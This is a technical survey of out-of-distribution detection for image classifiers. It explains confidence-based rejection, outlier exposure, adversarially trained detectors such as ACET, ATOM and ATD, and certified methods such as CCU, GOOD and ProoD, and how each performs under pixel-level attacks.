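# Certifiably robust and distance-aware out-of-distribution detection

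## Confidence, outliers and what a certificate promises

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognizing inputs that belong to none of the classes a classifier has learned. Such inputs are called out-of-distribution, or outliers, and inputs from the same source as the labeled training data are called in-distribution. An image classifier trained on labeled examples of K classes assigns every later image to one of those classes, even if the image is an outlier. A detection method gives each input a score and passes suspicious inputs to a person or to a safe fallback.

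Most detection methods are designed for good average results on test sets of outliers. One family of methods goes further by proving an upper bound on the classifier's confidence for every slightly altered version of an outlier. Another does so by building networks whose uncertainty grows with an input's distance from the training data.

As a running example, suppose a target classifier sorts photographs of military vehicles into ten types and is given a photograph of a combine harvester. The harvester is none of these, but the classifier still has to assign the ten types probabilities that sum to one.

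### Softmax confidence and rejection

The last layer of the network computes K numbers, the logits $f_1(x), \dots, f_K(x)$. The softmax function turns them into class probabilities, and the confidence is the largest of these:

$$p_k(x) = \frac{\exp f_k(x)}{\exp f_1(x) + \dots + \exp f_K(x)}, \qquad \mathrm{Conf}(x) = \max_k p_k(x).$$

Confidence cannot fall below 1/K, so with ten vehicle types it is at least 10%. It rises quickly with the gap between logits because of the exponential. If one logit exceeds nine equal ones by 5, the confidence is 94%.

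*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) proposed the simplest rejection rule, which accepts an input if the classifier's confidence reaches a threshold and otherwise rejects it. The rule works to a degree, because outliers tend to get lower confidence than correctly classified inputs. But the confidence values themselves are misleading. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, its average confidence was 91%.

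One reason is that softmax compares the classes with each other without measuring how well any of them fits the input. *Provable Guarantees for Understanding Out-of-distribution Detection* (Morteza and Li, 2021) illustrates this with two classes on a line, both bell curves of variance 1, centered at 2 and −2. The best possible classifier gives the class centered at 2 a probability of $1/(1+e^{-4x})$. At x = 10 this is within $10^{-17}$ of 1, although the density of that class there is only about $10^{-14}$ of its peak. In the same way, a harvester that looks slightly like a tank, and even less like the other nine types, can get high confidence.

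Newer networks still have this problem. AUC, the usual summary of detection quality, is the probability in percent that a random in-distribution input gets higher confidence than a random outlier, so 50 is chance level. *Leveraging Perturbation Robustness to Enhance Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports an average AUC of 78.6 over six outlier collections for softmax rejection with a classifier of 100 everyday object classes. Object detectors, which draw a box around each object and then classify it, have the same weakness. *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (Lee, Park and Kang, 2026) shows a giraffe that a detector labeled a horse with confidence 0.96.

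### Outlier exposure

An obvious remedy is to train the classifier to be uncertain on images that belong to no class. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, did this with a large collection of unrelated images. Outlier exposure (OE) adds a second term to the ordinary classification loss:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[-\log p_y(x)\big] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{x'}\Big[-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p_k(x')\Big].$$

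Here (x, y) is a labeled training example, x′ is a training outlier, and λ weights the second term (0.5 in their image experiments). The second term is the cross-entropy between the uniform distribution and the classifier's output. With ten classes, it reaches its minimum, log 10 ≈ 2.30, when every class has probability 10%. An output of 91% for one class and 1% for each of the others gives a value of 4.15, so training pushes such outputs toward uniformity.

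The target classifier would train on its labeled vehicles and on many pictures of farms, animals and furniture that need no labels. Ideally, the low confidence it learns on these pictures would carry over to the harvester, even if none of them shows a harvester. This largely worked in the 2018 experiments. Average AUC rose from 89.3 to 97.8 for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and from 73.1 to 87.9 for CIFAR-100, which has 100 different classes. A house-number classifier trained against natural photographs could also detect emojis and street-view letters as outliers.

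Outliers that resemble a known class are harder to detect. CIFAR-10 has a class "truck" and CIFAR-100 has a class "pickup truck". A test that treats CIFAR-10 as the known data and CIFAR-100 as the outliers counts a pickup as an outlier, so some errors in such a test reflect disagreement about what a class includes.

### Barely altered outliers

The OE loss controls the output at the training outliers themselves. It puts no direct limit on how steeply the output may change nearby, and an image has a great many values that can change at once. Suppose that near some outlier the lead of one logit over another changes at a rate $g_i$ with pixel value i. If each pixel value may move by at most ε, the lead can grow by about

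$$\varepsilon \sum_i |g_i|.$$

A CIFAR image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 pixel values. With ε = 0.01 and an average slope of 0.2, the sum is 6.1. If one alteration gives a single logit a lead of 6.1 over each of the other nine, the confidence rises from 10% to 98%.

In *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020) tested an OE classifier trained on CIFAR-10, using CIFAR-100 images as outliers. An automated attack searched for the alteration of each outlier that raised confidence most, changing no pixel value by more than 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. Such changes, at most about two and a half of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file, are hardly visible. The attack reduced the AUC from 92.4 to 11.0, so an altered outlier received higher confidence than a genuine CIFAR-10 image in roughly nine pairs out of ten. For a classifier without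 OE, the AUC fell from 84.3 to 13.0, so OE's advantage on unaltered outliers disappeared under attack.

Later work was consistent with this result. Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, trained OE again with a different network and different training outliers, and its AUC fell from 91.1 to below 1. In May 2026, Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio, in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, still described state-of-the-art detectors as highly susceptible to such attacks.

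The perturbation set is the set of altered versions under consideration. Bitterwolf and colleagues used an ℓ∞ ball, which limits the largest change to any one pixel value, whereas an ℓ2 ball limits the Euclidean length of the whole change. Moving all 3,072 values by 0.01 gives a change of Euclidean length 0.55. An ℓ2 ball of that radius also contains images in which a single value has moved by 0.5, which the ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.01 excludes. A radius therefore means little without the type of ball.

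An attack can find bad alterations but cannot show that none are left. A certificate can, because it is a proved upper bound on confidence that holds for every member of the perturbation set. In the 2020 experiment, the OE classifier had low confidence on a photograph of a chimpanzee, one of the outliers, but high confidence after an invisible change. Bitterwolf and colleagues introduced a method called GOOD, which uses interval bounds on confidence around outliers. These bounds proved that no alteration of the photograph within 0.01 could raise GOOD's confidence to 22.7%.

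### Four promises that are easy to confuse

"Provable" and "guaranteed" appear in this literature for at least four different things, and a system can have one of them without the others.

**Low confidence in a ball around a given outlier.** This is the certificate just described. For an outlier x and a radius ε it has the form

$$\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \mathrm{Conf}(x') \le c.$$

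The ball is the certified region for one image only. A certificate for one photograph of the harvester does not apply to a photograph taken from the other side of the field, because the two differ by far more than 0.01 at most pixels.

This kind of certificate covers altered outliers but not altered members of known classes. The classifier could still reject a slightly altered photograph of a tank, or label it as a truck, without violating the certificate. Meinke and colleagues left this case out on purpose, because robustness around known inputs usually lowers clean accuracy, the share of unaltered in-distribution test inputs that the classifier gets right. They also argue that some alterations make a known input so atypical that rejecting it is reasonable. Stoica and colleagues, by contrast, aim to resist attacks that lower a detection score as well as attacks that raise it.

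**Low confidence infinitely far from the data.** Ordinary networks with ReLU units, which replace negative values by zero, provably become overconfident in almost every direction as an input moves away without limit. CCU, which adds density models that lower confidence far from the training data, is one of the methods that prevent this. The guarantee concerns a limit such as

$$\lim_{\beta\to\infty} p_k(\beta x) = \frac{1}{K},$$

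where β scales up the input. Pixel values in a photograph run from 0 to 1, so β cannot grow far before the input stops being a photograph. The limit alone puts no cap on the confidence for the harvester. Meinke and colleagues accordingly prove it in a theorem of its own, separate from their bounds for balls around outliers.

**Uncertainty that grows with distance.** A distance-aware model, such as SNGP (a Gaussian process head on a distance-preserving network), is meant to be more uncertain about an input the farther it lies from the training data. This property covers the whole range from familiar to remote inputs, so it is more useful for actual photographs than a guarantee that applies only at infinite distance. However, a suitable distance measure is hard to choose. Two photographs of the same tank can differ at almost every pixel if the camera has moved, and a photograph of a harvester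 on the same background may be closer to one of them than they are to each other. Distance awareness also only ranks inputs by uncertainty, so without further bounds an operator cannot know how confident the model could become on an altered image of a harvester.

**Statistical limits on error rates.** Here the promise concerns the long-run frequency of mistakes over many inputs. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, study a standard way to limit false alarms, meaning in-distribution inputs that a detector flags as outliers. One sets aside n in-distribution inputs, computes their scores $s_i$, and ranks each new input among them:

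$$u(x) = \frac{1 + \#\{i : s_i \le s(x)\}}{n+1}.$$

If three of 99 held-out photographs of known vehicles score no higher than the harvester, then u = 4/100 = 0.04, and a detector that flags everything with u up to 0.05 flags the harvester. If a new photograph of a known vehicle comes from the same source as the 99, the chance of flagging it is at most 5%. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) explains that operators want this limit because each false alarm has to be investigated, and too many of them reduce trust in the system.

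The 5% is an average over possible held-out sets, and the error rate can be higher with an unlucky set. Bates and colleagues therefore construct a stricter version, which holds for the particular held-out set with a probability the user chooses.

The limit on false alarms holds for any score, even a useless one. If the score were a random number, the detector would flag about 5% of known vehicles and only about 5% of harvesters. An attacker can exploit this. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports a stress test in which the attacker moved each outlier part or most of the way toward its nearest in-distribution neighbor, measured on the network's features. The false-alarm rate never rose, as guaranteed, but the share of outliers detected fell from 0.615 to 0.004.

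Limiting missed outliers takes stronger assumptions. Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues (2018), in *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees*, assume a clean set of known inputs and an unlabeled set in which a fraction α of inputs are outliers. If $F_0$ and $F_m$ are the cumulative distributions of an anomaly score on the two sets, the distribution for the outliers alone follows by subtraction:

$$F_a = \frac{F_m - (1-\alpha)F_0}{\alpha}.$$

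The detector can then set its threshold to catch, say, 95% of outliers. The user has to know α or an upper bound on it, and future outliers have to come from the same source as those in the unlabeled set. The method also needs a lot of data, in proportion to 1/α². With α = 0.1, their theorem requires about 315,000 inputs in each set to guarantee, with 95% probability, that the detector catches at least 90% of outliers when it aims for 95%. This guarantee covers outliers as a group, whereas a certificate would cover one particular harvester.

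### Measuring detection under attack

AUC compares every in-distribution input x with every outlier z and counts how often x has the higher confidence. The worst-case AUC makes the same comparison after replacing the outlier's confidence by m(z), the highest confidence anywhere in its perturbation set:

$$\mathrm{AUC} = P\big(\mathrm{Conf}(x) > \mathrm{Conf}(z)\big), \qquad \mathrm{AUC}_{\text{worst}} = P\big(\mathrm{Conf}(x) > m(z)\big).$$

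Nobody can compute m(z) exactly for a network of realistic size, but it is possible to trap it between two numbers. An attack finds some altered version with confidence a(z), so m(z) is at least a(z). A certificate gives an upper bound u(z), so m(z) is at most u(z). Whenever x beats u(z) it also beats m(z), and whenever it beats m(z) it also beats a(z). Averaging over all pairs gives

$$\mathrm{GAUC} \le \mathrm{AUC}_{\text{worst}} \le \mathrm{AAUC}.$$

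The guaranteed AUC (GAUC) uses the certified bounds, and the attacked AUC (AAUC) uses the results of the attack. A stronger attack can lower the AAUC, and a tighter proof can raise the GAUC. OE has no certificate, so its GAUC is 0. The 2020 experiment therefore shows only that OE's true worst-case AUC lies between 0 and 11.0.

Suppose three in-distribution inputs have confidences 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two outliers have confidences 0.3 and 0.5. The outliers' certified bounds are 0.45 and 0.85, and an attack raises their confidences to 0.42 and 0.70. Pairing each in-distribution input with each outlier gives six pairs.

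| Value used for the outliers | Outlier A | Outlier B | Pairs in the right order | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered confidence | 0.30 | 0.50 | 5 of 6 | AUC = 83.3 |
| Confidence after attack | 0.42 | 0.70 | 4 of 6 | AAUC = 66.7 |
| Certified bound | 0.45 | 0.85 | 3 of 6 | GAUC = 50.0 |

Before any alteration, the only pair in the wrong order is 0.4 against 0.5. With the certified bounds, 0.9 exceeds both outliers, 0.8 exceeds only A, and 0.4 exceeds neither. We don't know whether any alteration of B can reach 0.8. If one can, the true worst case is 3/6; otherwise it is 4/6.

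The usual AUC formula counts a tie as half a win, so a classifier that returns the same confidence for every input gets an AUC of 50. Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend counting ties as losses, as the definitions above do, which gives that classifier an AUC of 0.

A deployed system also needs a threshold, and AUC does not measure performance at any particular one. The missed-outlier rate (FPR95) is the share of outliers a classifier accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of in-distribution inputs. This rate can be poor even when the AUC is respectable. For softmax rejection with a CIFAR-100 classifier, Morteza and Li list an average AUC of 75.5 and a missed-outlier rate of 80.4%. Hendrycks and colleagues instead use "FPR95" for the share of in-distribution inputs that raise a false alarm when the detector catches 95% of outliers, so their figures are not comparable with missed-outlier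 rates.

The missed-outlier rate also has attacked and guaranteed versions. Lower is better for this rate, which reverses the order, so the true worst case is at least the attacked rate and at most the guaranteed one. In the example, accepting at least 95% of three inputs means accepting all three, so the threshold is 0.4. Before the attack, only outlier B is accepted, so the rate is 50%. After the attack, both outliers are accepted, and the worst-case rate is 100% even though the guaranteed AUC is still 50.

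## ACET and ATOM, adversarially trained detectors without a certificate

ACET and ATOM are detectors that use adversarial training to try to close the gap that outlier exposure leaves around each training outlier. They run an attack on the outlier and train the network on what the attack finds. Neither detector has a certificate, so the evidence for their robustness consists of failed attacks.

### ACET: lowering the highest confidence found near an outlier

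Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, introduced adversarial confidence enhancing training, or ACET. It adds one term to the ordinary classification loss:

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{z}\Big[\max_{\|u-z\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\log \mathrm{Conf}(u)\Big].$$

Here z is a training outlier and u is an altered version of it. In each training iteration, an attack starts near z and takes 40 small steps toward higher confidence without leaving the ball. Training then updates the network's weights to lower the confidence at the most confident point found. With ten classes, the term's minimum is log 0.1 ≈ −2.30, which it reaches when every image in the ball has a confidence of 10%.

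The training outliers were noise. Half were training images with their pixels shuffled and half were random values, all blurred and then stretched to the full brightness range. Using noise allowed a very large ball, with ε = 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, because a ball around noise practically never contains an image that really looks like one of the training classes. A ball of that size around a photograph of a harvester might contain something that really looks like a tank, and training would then lower confidence where it should be high.

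Hein and colleagues also trained networks on the same noise without the attack. Those networks still assigned high confidence to images close to the noise. Outlier exposure has the same weakness near photographs.

### ATOM: choosing harder outliers

Chen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *ATOM*, kept the attack inside the training loop but gave the classifier an extra class, number K+1, for outliers. The detector rejects an input when the probability of this class reaches a threshold, so AUC figures for ATOM use that probability in place of confidence. The training loss is

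$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[-\log p_y(x)\big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x'}\Big[\max_{\|u-x'\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}-\log p_{K+1}(u)\Big],$$

with ε = 8/255 ≈ 0.031, or eight steps of an ordinary image file. The attack alters half of the outliers in each batch and leaves the rest as they are, so that the detector also learns from unaltered ones.

ATOM also selects its outliers, because most pictures in a large, unrelated collection soon become too easy to be useful. For example, a classifier of military vehicles quickly learns to reject sofas, so training on more sofas adds little, but a tractor may still be informative. At the start of each epoch, ATOM draws 400,000 candidates, sorts them from lowest to highest current outlier probability, skips the first fraction q and trains on the next 100,000.

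ATOM skips the hardest candidates because they may not be outliers. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are labeled subsets of 80 Million Tiny Images, the web collection that also supplied the outliers, and some near-copies of known images remain after the exact copies are removed. Chen and colleagues chose q using separate validation images. They set it to 0.125 for CIFAR-10, which discards the 50,000 hardest candidates, and to 0.5 for CIFAR-100, which discards 200,000.

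In their own tests, averaged over six outlier collections at ε = 8/255, both parts of the method mattered:

| Training method | Attacked AUC, CIFAR-10 | Attacked AUC, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Selected outliers, no attack in training | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Random outliers, attack in training | 68.6 | 58.8 |
| ATOM (selected outliers and attack) | 88.9 | 88.0 |

A longer attack with several restarts reduced ATOM's figures to 83.8 and 82.3. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 95.2%, slightly above the 94.4% of an ordinary classifier, so the method's only drawback seemed to be longer training (21 hours on one graphics card, against 5 for outlier exposure). It also helped against changes not used in training. Chen and colleagues made 75 versions of each outlier with blur, noise, weather effects and the like, and kept the one that fooled the detector most. ATOM's AUC for CIFAR-10 was 95.3 on these, against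 90.7 for outlier exposure. For CIFAR-100, however, its missed-outlier rate on them was 93%.

*ATOM* contains a theorem about a much simpler detector than the neural network that Chen and colleagues trained, and the theorem puts no bound on that network's output. The simpler detector accepts everything inside a sphere, and the known data are assumed to follow a $d$-dimensional Gaussian distribution. In one setting, selected outliers reduce the number of known examples needed from the order of $d^{3/4}$ to the order of $\sqrt d$, but the number of training outliers that the general theorem requires grows exponentially with $\sqrt d$.

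### The published models under a second test

Meinke and colleagues again attacked the trained models that Chen and colleagues had released. These included ACET models, which Chen and colleagues had trained for comparison, using web photographs instead of noise and ε = 8/255. The new test used a smaller radius, ε = 0.01. Since the smaller ball lies inside the larger one, the true worst-case AUC can only be higher there, and the models should have scored better than before.

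The table gives the results for SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, as the outliers. (The attacked value of 99.6 for ATOM on CIFAR-10 follows from the published average over six collections and the values for the other five.)

| Published model | Clean accuracy | AUC, unaltered | Attacked AUC at 8/255, original test | Attacked AUC at 0.01, re-test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATOM, CIFAR-10 | 95.2% | 99.6 | 99.6 | 8.6 |
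| ATOM, CIFAR-100 | 75.1% | 93.7 | 93.7 | 0.2 |
| ACET, CIFAR-10 | 91.5% | 95.0 | 69.4 | 87.6 |
| ACET, CIFAR-100 | 74.4% | 90.4 | 86.9 | 0.0 |

Of the ACET and ATOM models, only the ACET model for CIFAR-10 was as robust as intended. With CIFAR-100 images as outliers, its AUC under attack was 80.5, compared with 14.4 for ATOM. ATOM did only slightly better than plain outlier exposure, which trains without attacks and scored 6.0. Training with ACET lowered accuracy by about three points. The same method produced no robustness on CIFAR-100, where the AUC under attack was 0.2 with CIFAR-10 images as outliers.

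Meinke and colleagues describe the originally claimed results as near perfect. This description fits the results on single collections, such as the house numbers, better than the averages. Chen and colleagues themselves reported AUCs under attack of 71.8 and 68.4 for ATOM on two collections of indoor and outdoor scenes.

To check whether the released models were just unlucky, Meinke and colleagues retrained both methods with the original code, this time for ε = 0.01 and with a different network and different training outliers. ACET's CIFAR-10 model, which had been robust before, now had an attacked AUC of 4.0 on CIFAR-100 images. ATOM's CIFAR-100 model, which had collapsed before, now reached 50.3 on CIFAR-10 images and 67.0 on house numbers, but its accuracy was 68.3%, against 77.4% for an ordinary classifier.

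A single model's robustness also varied widely between outlier collections. Under attack, the retrained ACET model for CIFAR-10 scored above 91 on two sets of shrunken scene photographs, but only 5.6 on held-out images from the collection that had supplied its training outliers. Unfamiliar kinds of outlier therefore cannot explain all the failures. Testing this model only on the scene photographs would have made it look much more robust than it was.

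### Why a failed attack is weak evidence

In the original results, ATOM's CIFAR-100 model with house numbers as outliers had an AUC of 93.68 and a missed-outlier rate of 37.78% both before and after the attack. The identical figures were a warning sign, because the attack could change each of 3,072 pixel values by up to eight steps. Either none of those changes affected the detector or the attack had made little progress, and the re-test suggests the latter.

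Most attacks on neural networks follow a gradient. They compute how the detector's score changes with each pixel value, move the pixels a little in the direction that raises the chance of acceptance, and repeat. Where the slope is zero, there is no direction to follow. This can happen easily in a detector like ATOM, because the slope of $-\log p_{K+1}$ with respect to the outlier logit has size

$$1-p_{K+1}.$$

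If the outlier probability is $1-10^{-9}$, single-precision arithmetic rounds it to exactly 1, and the computed gradient is 0. The attack then stays at its starting point, and the detector appears robust at that outlier.

A detector's acceptance score can be flat near an outlier and still rise elsewhere in the perturbation ball. For example, the score could stay constant as one pixel value changes by up to 0.006, then climb to a sharp peak at 0.008. A gradient attack that starts on the flat part has no gradient to follow, so it never finds the peak, even though the peak is within a radius of 0.01.

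Adversarial training makes this problem worse because it rewards flatness. A detector that is flat only where the training attack usually searches has the same training loss as a perfectly robust detector, which is flat across the entire ball, and a similar attack cannot distinguish the two after training. Training can thus lower a(z), the confidence that the attack finds, while the true worst case m(z) stays high.

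Meinke and colleagues dealt with this by combining several gradient attacks, started from varied points, with a search that needs no gradients. Their results are still upper limits, and they thought it "not unlikely" that a more sophisticated attack would lower the scores of the retrained ACET and ATOM models further. The same caution applies to the published ACET model's score of 87.6. A certificate also helps show how good an attack was. For ProoD, which pairs a certified discriminator with an ordinary classifier, no attack could have lowered the AUCs in their main test by more than 1.4 points.

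### The 2022 case for adversarial training

Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2022), in *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!*, agreed that earlier tests had been too weak, but concluded that detectors needed better adversarial training. They objected that some researchers had attacked the classifier's labels instead of the detection score. For one defense tested this way, OSAD, an attack on the labels left the detection AUC at 81.3, while an attack on the score lowered it to 54.4. They also objected that others had used very small radii or left known inputs unaltered. When Azizmalayeri and colleagues attacked the score at ε = 8/255 and altered both outliers and known inputs, almost every existing method did worse than chance.

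Their own detector is called ATD, for adversarially trained discriminator, and has three parts:

- A feature extractor f, which is a classifier of the known classes without its last layer. It goes through adversarial training beforehand and stays fixed from then on.
- A discriminator D, which estimates from the features whether an input belongs to the known data.
- A generator G, which turns random numbers into artificial features and tries to make the discriminator accept them.

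The discriminator maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\log\min_{u}D(f(u))+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x'}\log\Big(1-\max_{u}D(f(u))\Big)+(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_{v}\log\big(1-D(G(v))\big),$$

where α is 0.5, v is random input to the generator, and u ranges over the ball around the known image x in the first term and around the real outlier x′ in the second. The attack thus makes known images look foreign and outliers look familiar. It leaves the generated features alone, because the generator is already trying to deceive the discriminator and a further attack made training less effective.

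The real training outliers were photographs of food, which have little in common with most test outliers. The generated features are meant to cover other kinds of outliers. For the vehicle classifier, some would ideally land near the features of a harvester. The robust extractor was essential. With an ordinarily trained one, the AUC on attacked outliers was only 14.7 for CIFAR-10.

Azizmalayeri and colleagues compared ATD with ATOM at ε = 8/255 (AUC in percent):

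| Detector and known data | Nothing altered | Outliers altered | Known inputs altered | Both altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATD, CIFAR-10 | 94.3 | 86.2 | 83.7 | 69.3 |
| ATOM, CIFAR-10 | 98.3 | 44.7 | 15.6 | 6.7 |
| ATD, CIFAR-100 | 87.7 | 73.9 | 73.4 | 55.3 |
| ATOM, CIFAR-100 | 92.5 | 72.8 | 8.9 | 8.5 |

ATD loses four to five points on unaltered inputs. Its clearest gain is on altered known inputs, which ATOM never trained on. ATOM's 72.8 on attacked CIFAR-100 outliers looks doubtful. Meinke and colleagues had reduced the published CIFAR-100 model's score to 15.0 or less on each of four outlier collections, in a ball about a third as wide. The two papers used different collections, but flat gradients would produce a gap this large, and the 72.8 came from a single type of gradient attack.

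The evidence for ATD itself is better. AutoAttack, a standard package of four attacks, reduced the 86.2 only to 86.1. On outliers altered to fool seven other detectors, ATD's AUC was at least 91.4. With TinyImageNet, a harder set of known data, ATD still had an AUC of 78.1 on outliers attacked at the smaller radius of 4/255. However, these results come from ATD's developers, and ATOM had also looked good until someone adapted the attacks to it.

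In an appendix, Azizmalayeri and colleagues argue that certified methods "cannot compete" with adversarial training at ε = 8/255, because they train on provable bounds rather than focusing on adversarial examples. They did not test any certified detectors. Meinke and colleagues did, at the same radius but on different outliers, and their results only partly support the argument. For CIFAR-10, ProoD's attacked AUCs were between 31 and 53, well below ATD's 86, but one version of GOOD, which uses interval bounds on confidence, ranged from 52 to 90. ProoD and GOOD had both been trained only for ε = 0.01. ATD's 86 also does not show that its worst case is better than that of a detector with a guaranteed AUC of, say, 40, because an attacked AUC is an upper limit on the worst case and a guaranteed AUC is a lower limit.

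## CCU, density models that lower confidence far from the training data

CCU (Certified Certain Uncertainty) adds two density models to a classifier in response to a theorem by Hein and colleagues. The theorem, proved in the paper that introduced ACET, limits what ACET or any other training method can achieve without a change of architecture.

### Why scaling up an input raises confidence

As long as no ReLU unit switches between passing on its value and outputting zero, the whole network acts as one affine function, that is, a matrix multiplication plus a constant. There are only finitely many on-off patterns, so the network divides the input space into finitely many flat-sided regions. On region r the logits are

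$$f(x) = V_r x + a_r.$$

Now multiply an input x by a growing factor β, so that βx moves outward along a straight line. The regions are convex, so the line cannot leave a region and come back to it later. Since there are finitely many regions, the line must end up in one of them for good. From there on, the lead of logit k over logit l is

$$\beta\,\langle v_k - v_l,\, x\rangle + a_k - a_l,$$

where $v_k$ is row k of the region's matrix. For the class whose row has the largest product with x, this lead grows without limit, and softmax drives the confidence toward 1. Suppose the product is 0.5 for each of nine rival classes and the constants cancel. Then β = 10 gives a confidence of 94%, and β = 20 gives 99.96%.

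The theorem holds for almost every x, as long as no region's matrix has two identical rows. A normally trained network would hardly ever have such a matrix. Dividing all logits by a constant, a common way to correct overconfidence, makes confidence grow more slowly, but it still approaches 1.

Hein and colleagues contrasted this with radial basis function networks, whose logits are sums of bell-shaped bumps centered on the training points. Far from every training point, all the bumps are close to zero, so the classes get nearly equal probabilities. They considered finding a neural network with the same property a very important open problem.

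### Mixing the classifier with a uniform distribution

Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards Neural Networks That Provably Know When They Don't Know*, kept the ReLU classifier but assumed that each input comes either from the in-distribution (i) or from a source of outliers (o). For an in-distribution input, the softmax output p(y|x, i) applies. For an outlier, each of the K classes gets probability 1/K. Weighting the two cases by their densities gives

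$$p(y|x) = \frac{p(y|x,i)\,p(x|i) + \frac{\lambda}{K}\,p(x|o)}{p(x|i) + \lambda\,p(x|o)}.$$

Here λ is the assumed ratio of outliers to in-distribution inputs, which Meinke and Hein set to 1. Suppose the vehicle classifier is 99% confident that a photograph shows a tank. If the in-distribution density is nine times the outlier density, CCU's confidence is 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.1, or about 90%. If the outlier density is instead nine times the in-distribution density, the confidence is about 19%. The mixing never changes the order of the classes, so it cannot change the predicted label.

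Each density is a Gaussian mixture, a sum of 100 bell-shaped components:

$$p(x|i) = \sum_k w_k \exp\Big(-\frac{d(x,\mu_k)^2}{2\sigma_k^2}\Big), \qquad p(x|o) = \sum_l w'_l \exp\Big(-\frac{d(x,\nu_l)^2}{2\theta_l^2}\Big).$$

Other generative models can describe images much better, but they offer no direct way to control the density they assign far from the data. Training fits the classifier and both mixtures together, using the 80 Million Tiny Images collection as outliers. The class-probability part of the loss is the outlier exposure loss, applied to the mixed output.

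Far from all the data both densities approach zero, so the outcome depends on which one falls faster. With a single component in each mixture and a shared center, the ratio at distance r is

$$\frac{p(x|i)}{p(x|o)} = \frac{w}{w'}\exp\Big(-\frac{r^2}{2}\Big[\frac{1}{\sigma^2}-\frac{1}{\theta^2}\Big]\Big).$$

If the outlier component is wider (θ > σ), the ratio falls to zero and CCU's prediction approaches the uniform distribution. If it is narrower, the ratio grows without limit, and CCU would rely on the ReLU classifier where it is most overconfident. Training therefore keeps every outlier component at least twice as wide as the widest in-distribution component.

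The main theorem makes this precise for full mixtures. For any ε > 0 there is an explicit distance, which depends on the centers, widths and weights, such that every input z farther than this from all training examples satisfies

$$p(y|z) \le \frac{1+\epsilon}{K} \quad \text{for every class } y.$$

In the single-component case with θ = 2σ, ten classes and the 3,072 pixel values of a CIFAR image, confidence is guaranteed to be below 11% from a distance of about 75σ from the center. A typical draw from the in-distribution component lies at about 55σ, so an input has to be over a third farther out than a typical known image. A photograph of a harvester in a field has much the same colors and textures as one of a tank, so it would probably be too close for the theorem to apply.

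### A bound for a whole ball

A corollary covers altered versions of a given input $x_0$, and these were the first certificates of low confidence around an outlier:

$$\max_{d(x,x_0)\le R} p(y|x) \le \frac{1}{K}\cdot\frac{1+Kb/\lambda}{1+b/\lambda}, \qquad b = \frac{\sum_k w_k \exp\big(-\max\{d(x_0,\mu_k)-R,\,0\}^2/2\sigma_k^2\big)}{\sum_l w'_l \exp\big(-(d(x_0,\nu_l)+R)^2/2\theta_l^2\big)}.$$

The number b is an upper bound on the density ratio p(x|i)/p(x|o) anywhere in the ball. Its numerator is computed as if the alteration moved the input by R straight toward every in-distribution center, and its denominator as if it moved the input by R straight away from every outlier center. One alteration can rarely do all of this, so b is usually larger than the true maximum ratio in the ball.

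With ten classes, λ = 1 and b = 0.01, the outlier density is at least 100 times the in-distribution density throughout the ball, and confidence is at most 0.1 × 1.1/1.01 ≈ 0.109. The bound rises to 0.18 at b = 0.1 and to 0.55 at b = 1.

The ball is round only in a metric fitted to the data,

$$d(x,y) = \big\|C^{-1/2}(x-y)\big\|_2,$$

where C is the covariance matrix of the training images, adjusted so that no eigenvalue is smaller than a millionth of the largest. A change counts as small if training images often differ in that way, and as large if they rarely do. For two changes of equal Euclidean length, the distances can differ by a factor of up to 1,000. In ordinary pixel space, the ball is therefore a very elongated ellipsoid.

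### Attacks around noise images

To test the certificates, Meinke and Hein took 200 images of uniform random noise and computed the largest ball around each in which CCU's confidence is provably at most 1.1/K (11% for ten classes). They then attacked CCU and nine other methods inside these balls, using 500 steps and 50 restarts. An attack succeeded if it raised a method's confidence above its median confidence on in-distribution test images.

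| Method | Clean accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Successful attacks, CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy, CIFAR-100 | Successful attacks, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 94.4% | 100% | 76.7% | 100% |
| Outlier exposure | 95.3% | 100% | 75.3% | 100% |
| ACET | 93.9% | 0% | 74.8% | 3.5% |
| CCU | 94.2% | 0% | 74.1% | 0% |

Under attack, six of the nine competitors, including outlier exposure, failed on every noise image for all five in-distribution datasets. But outlier exposure had an AUC of 98.8 on unaltered noise when CIFAR-10 was the in-distribution dataset, so a test without attacks would not have revealed the problem.

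The comparison favors CCU because CCU's certificate determined the size and shape of each ball. Meinke and Hein also trained a version of ACET on uniform noise, with ℓ∞ balls of radius 0.3. Attacks against this version succeeded on 64.5% of the noise images for CIFAR-10 and 96.5% for CIFAR-100. Meinke and Hein attribute this to the small overlap between the ℓ∞ balls and CCU's ellipsoids.

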